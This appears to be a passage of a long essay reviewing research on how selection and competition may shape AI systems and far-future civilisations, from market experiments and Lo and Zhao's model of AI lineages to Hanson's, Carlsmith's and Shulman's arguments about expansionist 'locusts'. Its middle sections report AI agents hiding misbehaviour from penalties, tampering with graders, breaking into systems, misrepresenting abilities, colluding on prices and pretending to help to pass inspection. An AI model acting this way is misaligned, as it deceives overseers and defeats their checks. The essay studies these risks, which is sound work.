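A buyer who can check at least some of the work could prevent the collapse. On the averages in the table, an accurate agent writes 283 more tokens per question than a silent one and makes 84 fewer mistakes per 100 questions. If the buyer charged for tokens and fined mistakes, the accurate agent would be more profitable once the fine exceeded about 340 units per mistake. The buyer would also have to pay far more than 100 units per answer, or the accurate agents would all go bankrupt. Pilgrim and colleagues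 suggest testing mixed markets like this but haven't yet done so.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of task, and the agents never trade or communicate. It shows that selection can ruin a quality that is not rewarded, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real markets.

Pilgrim and colleagues describe other experiments that let agents adapt deliberately. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying and colleagues had agents bid for contracts, reflect on the results and rewrite their own instructions. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Tian (2026) found that two agents in a market could learn to coordinate their prices when another model gave them strategic advice.

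Selection doesn't always make agents behave worse. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game about giving to others, and let the most successful half survive each of ten generations. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on GPT-4o, and showed no reliable increase among those built on Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no neutral condition, so some of these changes may have come from how the models rewrote strategies rather than from selection.

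### Wild animals or livestock?

Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that natural selection will act on AI systems and favour selfish ones. AI systems vary, new ones inherit features from old ones, and some spread more widely than others, which is all that natural selection requires.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines a trait as selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. A system that puts people out of work is selfish in this sense even if it has no concept of a person, and so is one that helps developers build AI that is harder to understand. The definition seems too broad, since a combine harvester also puts people out of work, but it makes clear that the danger does not depend on what an AI wants.

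The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Nobody chooses which animals breed in the wild, but dog breeders do choose, and over many generations this has produced dogs that suit people. If developers and customers direct the evolution of AI in a similar way, they select for usefulness, and there is much less reason to expect a drive for dominance.

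Boudry accepts part of Hendrycks's argument. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it works as well in computers as in living things. He finds this a better reason for concern than the more common argument that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to preserve itself. He disagrees with Hendrycks about whether AI is evolving in the wild.

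The biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more worried. In their 2026 paper *Evolvable AI*, they warn of a new "major transition in evolution", a term biologists use for changes such as the origin of multicellular life. They consider both AI that people breed and AI that evolves in the wild. Boudry calls the paper important in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, but he argued in a reply letter, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, that evolvable AI is "not yet" a Darwinian threat. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that the threat is too serious to leave to intuition.

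The comparison with breeding is convincing about drives for dominance but much less reassuring about near misses. Egg breeders also chose which hens reproduced, and still produced a line that was deadly in shared cages. The audience in El and Zou's experiment also chose the winners, and misleading pitches became slightly more common. People who select for usefulness get the kind they can see, but they may also get something that helps one person at another's expense, as a misleading pitch helps a seller.

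Hendrycks also doubts that people can remove selfishness from AI systems by selecting against it. A system that recognises when someone is testing it can behave well during the test, so selecting the systems that pass may not change how they behave elsewhere.

Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions whether language models have any drives to breed out. Living things have to maintain themselves or die, and evolution has given them inner guides that help them survive. For example, an animal that spits out bitter berries avoids poison without having to learn by eating it. A language model produces text for people and takes its goals from their prompts. Heylighen concludes that it has no motive of its own to survive, compete or dominate.

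This is a good reason not to assume that a language model fears being switched off. But the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market had no drive to save money, and selection still filled the market with agents that saved it. If goals come from prompts, and people copy the prompts of successful agents, the goals can evolve too. A prompt that happened to make an agent harder to replace might spread for that reason. Ramsey and Tao make a related point in the title of a 2026 paper, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*.

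The two sides might agree that AI stays domesticated only while its spread depends on people. A stray dog still has the traits people bred into it, but people no longer choose its mate. The important questions are then whether dependence on people is enough to keep AI helpful, and what happens as that dependence weakens.

### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this competition mathematically. In their model, a lineage is a family of AI copies that share a tendency to help people. Each copy is either *aligned*, meaning it helps people, which leaves it fewer resources to copy itself, or *self-directed*, meaning it uses all its resources to copy itself.

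Helping people might make society richer and better able to support AI. But every lineage would share that benefit, including those that never help, so helpful lineages would gain no advantage unless they also got some reward that the others didn't.

Lo and Zhao find that the way AI systems fail can favour helpful ones. Copies of a model share the same weights and often run in the same data centres, so a single fault can stop them all at once. If people mainly restore the copies that have been helpful, helping works as insurance against such faults.

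Suppose a disaster strikes in 5 per cent of the cycles in which developers train and deploy new models. In a normal cycle, a self-directed copy leaves 2 copies and a helpful one leaves 1.8, because helping uses 10 per cent of its resources. In a disaster, people restore every helpful copy and no others. The table shows the growth of four lineages over 19 normal cycles and one disaster.

| Share of copies that help | Growth in a normal cycle | Growth in a disaster | Final size, starting from 1 |
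|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 2 | × 0 | 0 |
| 10% | × 1.98 | × 0.1 | 43,000 |
| 50% | × 1.9 | × 0.5 | 99,000 |
| 100% | × 1.8 | × 1 | 71,000 |

The lineage that never helps grows fastest until the disaster wipes it out, while the one that always helps gives up more growth than it needs to for protection. Selection favours the lineage in which half the copies help, even if no copy understands why.

In general, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is

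p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h/H)/r,

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. Here p is the chance of a disaster and c is the cost of helping. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, and r is the difference between the two, 2s − 1. H measures how well people can restore copies, and h how well the lineage can restore itself.

The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is subtracted because people sometimes restore self-directed copies by mistake, so those copies get some protection anyway. The third is subtracted because a lineage that can restore itself needs people less.

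These deductions create two thresholds. In the example, if the lineage cannot restore itself at all, selection favours giving no help once s falls to about 0.74. If people never make mistakes, selection favours giving no help once the lineage can restore itself about 53 per cent as well as people can. This second threshold is lower when disasters are rarer, falling to about 20 per cent when the chance of disaster is 2 per cent.

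People could also reward helpful copies in normal cycles, for instance with money or computing power. If a reward is worth a fraction B of a copy's normal output, and rB is at least c, selection favours lineages in which every copy helps. With s at 0.9 and a 10 per cent cost of helping, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's judgements in place of genetic relatedness.

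### How the incentive to help can disappear

An AI lineage might build its own backup systems. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection depends on how much protection a lineage gets per unit of resources from helping people and from backups. If backups come to provide even slightly more, selection favours putting everything into backups, and helping stops abruptly.

The incentive can also disappear without any new technology. If the number of copies grows but the number of engineers who restore them doesn't, each copy can expect less help after a disaster. Even a modest ability to recover alone then matters more, until the lineage passes the second threshold.

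People may also stop rewarding helpful systems. Checking which systems are helpful takes effort, and people who never check benefit from the results too. In the model, checking dies out unless those who do it get some extra benefit. Even then, it can spread only when checking is already common enough for AI systems to respond to it. Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited trait, which makes this part of the model less realistic, because a government could require checks within a few years, long before natural selection had any noticeable effect on people.

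People could instead control AI directly by limiting the spread of systems they judge to be self-directed. This is close to breeding, and it works only if the penalty is neither too small nor too large. Suppose helping slows a system's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to help slows it by 15 per cent and escaping human control slows it by 20 per cent. Inspectors misjudge 10 per cent of the systems that neither pretend nor escape. Real helpfulness then wins only if the penalty cuts a system's growth by between about 12 and 56 per cent. With a lower penalty, openly self-directed systems grow fastest. With a higher one, mistaken penalties slow helpful systems so much that those that pretend grow faster, because in this model they always pass inspection.

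Lo and Zhao cite evidence that AI systems learn to get round checks. When developers strongly penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, the models hid it instead of stopping. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents put much of their activity into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. These cases show that pretence and escape are possible, but they don't show how much a system in the model would lose by doing either.

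Once people lose control of AI, the helpfulness they bred into it may not last. Suppose helping leaves a lineage 5 per cent smaller each cycle than it would otherwise be, and nobody rewards it. A fully helpful lineage that starts at the same size as a self-directed one will then be only about 8 per cent as large after 50 cycles. Lo and Zhao estimate that one human generation contains between 25 and 120 such cycles.

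### Why some help may be too little

Selection favours the amount of helping that is best for the lineage, which may be less than people need. In the example, if s is 0.9 and the lineage can restore itself a tenth as well as people can, about 26 per cent of its copies help. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful copies increase human population growth and self-directed ones reduce it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people.

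People survive in the long run only if at least half the copies are helpful, assuming that a self-directed copy does as much harm as a helpful one does good and that AI's influence can grow without limit. If only 26 per cent are helpful, the human population eventually dies out, provided that AI can keep outgrowing it without human help. If a helpful copy instead does three times as much good as a self-directed one does harm, the required share is only 25 per cent, so people survive at 26 per cent. The model therefore has a sharp threshold, as some of the one-optimiser cases do, and a small change in one number separates a good outcome from a terrible one.

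If AI depends entirely on people to restore it, people have some protection even when too few copies help. A shrinking human population restores fewer copies after each disaster, so the AI population shrinks too and people can recover.

Chance can also decide the outcome. In one set of simulations, more people meant better restoration, which gave AI more reason to help, which led to more people. But AI was also becoming more abundant, which made its lack of help more harmful. The 1,000 runs had the same starting point but different random disasters, and helping reached the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of them. Early disasters improved people's chances by slowing the growth of AI.

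Nobody has measured the quantities this model depends on. There is no record of disasters that destroy all AI copies except those people restore, and such disasters may be very rare, since a saved copy of an AI system can be restarted elsewhere. The harm from self-directed copies is also an assumption. A system that spends all its resources on its own growth might earn them by selling things people want, and would then be much less harmful than assumed.

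Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking values, all with AI that cannot restore itself. Selection favoured enough helping in only 2.4 per cent of them. They warn that this is not a probability, because they chose the ranges for illustration. The comparisons between cases are more informative. They changed one factor at a time, and the figure rose to between 5.5 and 20.1 per cent when they made disasters more common, made human judgements more accurate, reduced what helpers give up or lowered the required share. A reward in normal cycles worth 20 per cent of a copy's output raised it to 36.4 per cent.

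## Could good values be outcompeted in the long run?

A lineage that spends some of its resources on things other than its own growth tends to fall behind one that spends everything on growth. If this contest ran for billions of years across many galaxies, a tiny difference might decide who controls almost everything. The economist Hanson (1998) models a contest on this scale in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*.

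Hanson's colonists travel between *oases*, places with useful resources, such as stars. A ship, or *seed*, lands at an oasis and founds a colony, which grows for a while and then launches its own seeds. Many of these hit dust or break down on the way. Ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light are hard to police, so nobody can enforce property rights over empty oases, and each one goes to whoever lands first. The colonists have varied values and no common government. Hanson works out which of them would be at the front of the expansion after a very long time.

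Suppose a colony takes 1,000 years to build a million seeds, which fly at half the speed of light. Accidents destroy half the remaining seeds every 10 light-years. If the seeds land after 100 light-years, about 1,000 survive, and each cycle takes 1,200 years. If they land after 200 light-years, only about one survives, and each cycle takes 1,400 years. Colonists who make short hops have far more descendants, but their front advances at 8 per cent of the speed of light, compared with 14 per cent for those who make long hops. After a million years, the long-hop colonists are about 60,000 light-years ahead.

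Hanson shows that the same thing happens under quite general assumptions. In a stable front, each colony founds one successful new colony on average. If more seeds succeeded, some colonists could trade the surplus for extra speed and pull ahead. In the example, a colony at the front therefore spends everything it has on a million ships to found one new colony.

Colonists at the front want resources that support rapid growth, and may also leave most of a star's light and mass unused because these take too long to exploit. Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. If colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, they hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilisations.

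Living well at each stop would slow a lineage only slightly. If a colony in the example spent 1 per cent of its resources on a good life, it could launch 990,000 seeds instead of a million. It would have to make slightly shorter hops for one seed to survive, so its front would advance about 0.05 per cent more slowly. But by the time the fastest front had covered a billion light-years, the slower one would be about 500,000 light-years behind, and every useful oasis it reached would already be taken or burnt.

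Hanson says that this follows from a set of assumptions, and that other reasonable assumptions are possible. He leaves out agreements between colonies, and says that slower waves of colonists with different preferences might follow the first wave and use what it left. Stars contain most of the ordinary resources, so a patient civilisation that arrived late could still do a great deal with what remained.

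### Minds without leisure or experience

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom imagines a time when minds run on computers and can be copied and taken apart. A mind that needs to do arithmetic or recognise faces could then hire a specialised module instead of using its own. If the most productive combinations of modules outcompete the rest, the economy might end up full of intricate activity with nobody conscious to enjoy it.

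In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but lose everything except work. People spend a lot of time on humour, art, games and conversation, and some of these may have evolved because they are hard-to-fake signs of health or talent. If employers and partners could inspect a mind directly, those signs would no longer be worth the time they take. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but he argues that nothing in evolution guarantees that traits favoured in the past will stay favoured.

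In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) treats such losses as one case of a much wider pattern, which he names after an ancient god to whom people sacrificed children. When a competition rewards one thing, anyone who can get more of that thing by giving up another value gains an advantage. Once everyone has done so, their relative positions are unchanged and they are all worse off. His examples include arms races and governments that cut taxes to attract business from each other.

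In another of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each earns $1,000 a month when the water is clean, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms run filters, each earns $700, and if none do, each earns nothing. But a single farm that switches its filter off earns $999, while the others drop to $699, so each owner is tempted to do the same.

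### Competition that everyone would rather stop

In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith says that Alexander's essay does not adequately separate two problems. One is *negative-sum competition*, which leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. In the fish farm example, every owner prefers $700 to nothing, so they all have reason to sign a contract that fines anyone who switches off a filter, although the contract may be hard to enforce.

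A race to colonise space could have the same structure. Two civilisations that both want galaxies for some later purpose would lose if they burned them to get ahead, so they could agree to divide the territory and travel more slowly. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases, partly because better technology may help the parties make credible commitments.

Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, also argues that which kinds of descendants fill the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. Living things so far have coordinated only locally, within a body or a tribe. If agreement about space is possible at all, it is probably easiest before anyone leaves, while the parties are close enough to inspect one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the challenges that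 advanced AI might soon bring, and recommends starting early on a legal framework for claims to those resources. Hanson's assumption that empty oases belong to whoever lands first would no longer hold under such a framework, at least if somebody could enforce it.

Some of Alexander's critics think that people already escape these traps more often than he suggests. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that he seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95 per cent selfish. In the lake example, that much niceness would not by itself keep the filters on. An owner who gives other people's losses 5 per cent of the weight of his own counts the harm from his waste as about $51, which is less than the $300 he saves by switching his filter off. He would have to give their losses a weight of about 30 per cent to leave it on. But a little goodwill might be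 enough to make owners report cheats or help pay for an inspector.

A forum discussion of *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) uses examples from real institutions to show that competition often erodes them only partly. Science has severe problems, but scientists have worked together to expose poor statistical methods and improve their standards. Many governments are corrupt, but few take most of their country's wealth. These examples span a few centuries at most, so they are weaker evidence about a contest that lasts for billions of years.

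### Copying a rival's strategy

The other problem is that good values might put agents at a disadvantage even when no agreement could make everyone better off. This depends on whether the *strategy-stealing assumption* is true. This is the claim that agents with good values can copy any rival's winning strategy, and so have no inherent disadvantage.

The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied the idea to the future in 2019. If people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and AI systems with other goals control 1 per cent, people might hope to keep about 99 per cent of the influence over the long-run future, because they can copy whatever ways of saving, investing and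 defending themselves work best for the AI systems.

Carlsmith gives the example of a utilitarian and an AI that wants paperclips. Both need galaxies, so both should explore, build and fight in the same way. They differ only at the end, when the utilitarian uses its galaxies for happy minds and the AI uses them for paperclips.

The assumption could hold even if humans were poor workers. Carlsmith thinks human labour will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive with advanced AI, but he distinguishes between who does the work and whose values direct it. Parents who hire a guard for their children, for example, don't have to be strong themselves. If AI systems worked faithfully for people, human values could remain competitive even after human labour no longer was.

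The assumption fails most clearly if a rival wants only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. Carlsmith calls such agents "locusts". Suppose burning an entire galaxy would let an agent reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. A locust would burn it, but the paperclip maximiser usually wouldn't, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips.

The utilitarian can copy this strategy only by destroying what it is competing for. An agreement would be little help either, because locusts are like a fish farmer who likes dirty water and would refuse to sign the contract whatever he was offered. They might accept a border if fighting slowed their expansion, but they would still burn everything on their own side.

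Carlsmith lists several other advantages that a rival might have:

- It may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when a good agent refuses to.
- The most effective strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, but that is a short record from which to judge every possible political system.
- Good agents may have to protect fragile biological humans, whom an enemy can threaten.
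- A rival that doesn't care what its successors value saves the expense of keeping their values stable.
- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others.
- A rival that reflects less can act sooner, even if it makes mistakes by its own standards.

Most of these disadvantages would matter long before anyone reached another star, but they exist only relative to particular rivals. A paperclip maximiser that refused to lie would have the same handicap as an honest utilitarian. Carlsmith acknowledges that he gets to choose the rival, and that it would be surprising if no possible value system had an advantage over good values. In practice, the risk depends on whether the dangerous rivals will exist and have enough resources to matter.

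### Expand first, spend later

Carl Shulman made the main case for optimism in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start using their resources for happiness.

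In the meantime, their probes would only have to carry instructions about what to do later. A probe that can cross space and build copies of itself already needs a huge amount of information, and Shulman supposed that the extra instructions might add a billionth to it. The engines, fuel and shielding would be far heavier than the memory, so the slowdown might be one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which would matter much less than chance events such as collisions with meteorites.

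A simple calculation shows how small the slowdown has to be. Suppose the two civilisations start a distance L apart and the slower one loses a fraction ε of its speed. If we ignore the expansion of space, the slower civilisation is first to reach everything inside a sphere with a radius of about L/(2ε), and the faster one is first everywhere else. In the table, L is 10 light-years.

| Speed disadvantage | Radius of the region the slower civilisation reaches first |
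|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 500 light-years |
| 0.05 per cent | 10,000 light-years |
| One in a million | 5 million light-years |
| One in a billion | 5 billion light-years |
| One in a trillion | 5 trillion light-years |

The colony in the second row spends 1 per cent of its resources on living well at each stop and ends up with less than one galaxy, whereas the same spending at the end would be harmless. In the last row, which contains Shulman's figure, the radius is far larger than the region anyone could ever reach, so the Eudaimonians would get about half of that region.

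The expansion of our universe carries distant galaxies away too fast for any ship to catch, and Shulman put the limit of what can be reached at a few billion light-years. The race to reach galaxies therefore ends before very small differences have much effect. In an infinite universe that was equally accessible everywhere, even a disadvantage of one in a trillion would eventually be decisive.

The Eudaimonians would also have to match the Locusts in burning resources for speed. Early on, they would want to, because burning one galaxy might help them reach many others, which is worthwhile by their own standards. As the accessible universe filled up, burning would gain them less and less, and they would stop, since they want to use galaxies and would have no reason to burn the last ones. They would still waste some resources to reach more galaxies, but they would not lose everything they reached.

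### Can values survive the wait?

Waiting to use resources works only if the agents who reach the last galaxies still want what the first ones wanted. Computers have an advantage over animals because they can compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors. Shulman therefore expected mutation to be many orders of magnitude rarer in computers than in living things.

But copying instructions exactly is easier than designing a more capable successor that shares one's goals. A civilisation that cares about its successors' values has to check each new design, while one that wants only powerful successors can skip much of this. In the earlier example, with cycles of 1,400 years, one extra year of checking per cycle would slow the front by 0.07 per cent. If a less careful rival started 10 light-years away, the careful civilisation would arrive first only within about 7,000 light-years.

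How much this matters depends on the number of cycles. At 200 light-years a hop, crossing a billion light-years takes five million cycles, which gives selection many chances to act. *Space races* points out that Hanson's result relies on short distances and many generations, whereas long-range colonisation has few generations and uses limited resources. *Relativistic Colonization* reports an argument that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then copy itself and spread to the stars there, so designers would have to get the instructions right once or twice instead of five million times.

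Long-range launches create a different problem, because the outcome depends heavily on who leaves first. Suppose two civilisations 10 light-years apart send probes straight to every galaxy at nearly the speed of light. If one spends an extra year checking its designs, it still reaches about 45 per cent of the galaxies first, but if it spends ten extra years, it reaches almost none first. A comment on Carlsmith's talk raises the worry that a race to launch could penalise people who want to reflect or put safeguards in place before anyone leaves.

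Rivals that start on the same planet don't have even this 10-light-year buffer, but they can much more easily stop one another from launching or agree on a launch date.

### Holding on to what one reaches

These calculations assume that whoever reaches a galaxy first can keep it. If locusts could easily take it later, the Eudaimonians might have to spend everything on weapons and never be able to spend resources on happiness. Locusts would not agree to disarm, because an arms race is another way to consume resources.

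A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defenders have the advantage in space. Everything is far apart and takes a lot of resources to reach quickly, so those who arrive first can protect themselves with a small fraction of their resources unless the attacker sends far more. The commenter concludes that doing nothing about locusts might lose about 20 per cent of the future's value on average.

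That average combines a four-in-five chance of losing little with a one-in-five chance of losing nearly everything. By the definition used here, the bad case is catastrophic, but the average loss is not. The estimate also seems to assume that good civilisations reach most galaxies first. A defender's advantage would protect locusts too, so it wouldn't help with galaxies they had already taken. The 80 per cent figure is a personal judgement about technology that doesn't exist.

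There are specific reasons to doubt it. The most efficient structures for using a star's energy may be too large to dodge an attack. If so, defending them would take a lot of resources. Another possibility is *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Physicists do not know whether anyone could trigger it. If someone could, then according to another of the comments, a group with very few resources might destroy everything unless there was effective policing everywhere.

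### Would the winners' world be worthless?

Even if expansionists win, their world might contain something good. Competition has produced human moral feeling, and some optimists conclude that it tends to produce cooperation and values we would recognise.

Human history supports only part of this. People have cooperated best with those who were useful to them or strong enough to resist. Their treatment of other animals suggests that the powerful can cooperate with each other while treating the weak with great cruelty. Markets have a similar limit because, as Carlsmith notes, they serve people's preferences in proportion to how much those people can pay. Two unconscious systems could trade staples for paperclips efficiently without benefiting any conscious being.

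He nevertheless thinks that the usual picture of a locust world, a grey mass of mindless replicators, may be too bleak. Serious competitors would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be extremely intelligent and keep learning. Their world would contain a great deal of consciousness if any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, but perhaps none if consciousness is peculiar to animal brains. Nobody knows which is true, so it is also unclear how seriously to take Bostrom's unconscious economy.

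Carlsmith is more doubtful about pleasure and beauty. He questions the view that beauty is the same as fitness for a purpose. Its supporters give the gazelle as an example, but he replies that missiles, which also suit their purpose, are not that beautiful.

Competition may at least prevent monotony, because there is no single scale of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. A world of expansionists might contain many changing ways of life instead of endless copies of one. Carlsmith compares such a world to nature, which people already disagree about. It would also contain war, and he thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly be bad enough that nobody should simply let it happen.

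### What restraint would require

If agreement cannot stop locusts, the remaining option is to prevent them from arising or growing strong. Carlsmith mentions a ban on creating agents with such values, and limits on space colonisation, population growth, technological progress or military power. He compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

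Bostrom thought that controlling evolution would require a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a powerful AI. Alexander rejected authoritarian rule because a society that suppressed competition at home would probably lose to foreign civilisations that did not. He hoped instead for what he called a Gardener, an entity powerful enough to end such contests and optimise for human values.

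A Gardener would replace competition with one extremely powerful optimiser. If its idea of human values left out an attribute, or its score ignored diminishing returns, it could lose most of the attainable value even with no rivals. It would be much harder to correct than a company or a government, because nobody would be strong enough to overrule it. People who fear competition may therefore recommend the opposite remedy from people who fear a slightly wrong goal, and each remedy makes the other danger worse.

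Restraint might also fail. A government that controlled the whole world would still contain departments, factions and individuals, and those that cared most about power would tend to gain it. People can also start out wanting things such as growth or influence only as a means, then come to value them for their own sake. Carlsmith sees this as a steady pull towards locust-like values. A government would need extraordinary foresight to prevent this at every level.

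The attempt could do great harm even if it succeeded. People who support more control usually imagine their favourite version, but they may get a totalitarian one. A milder regime might still keep newcomers out, as a guild does, and end experiment and discovery. The future could then lose most of its value through stagnation, which would be especially bad if the preserved values were mistaken.

Carlsmith's conclusion is tentative. He is optimistic that agreements can prevent many forms of negative-sum competition, but thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. He allows that a locust-like future might be acceptable, but believes the best futures would require "a good deal" of restraint on competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned, despite the many risks.

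How much restraint is needed depends heavily on whether Shulman's argument is right. If good civilisations can expand almost as fast as locusts and hold what they reach, it may be enough to keep locusts from gaining a large share of resources before the expansion begins. Locusts that appeared later, inside settled and well-defended territory, could consume little. A temporary and fairly narrow restriction could then provide most of the protection needed, with much less risk of tyranny than permanent control over how everyone lives. If attackers have the advantage, or if a small group could trigger something like vacuum decay, the restriction would have to cover every settlement and never end.

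A civilisation's restrictions on its own members would not stop power-maximisers from another civilisation. Carlsmith accepts that if a restrained civilisation met fully developed power-maximisers, it would probably lose to them or be drawn into an arms race. He guesses that life is so rare, and the universe so large, that there may be nobody else within reach.
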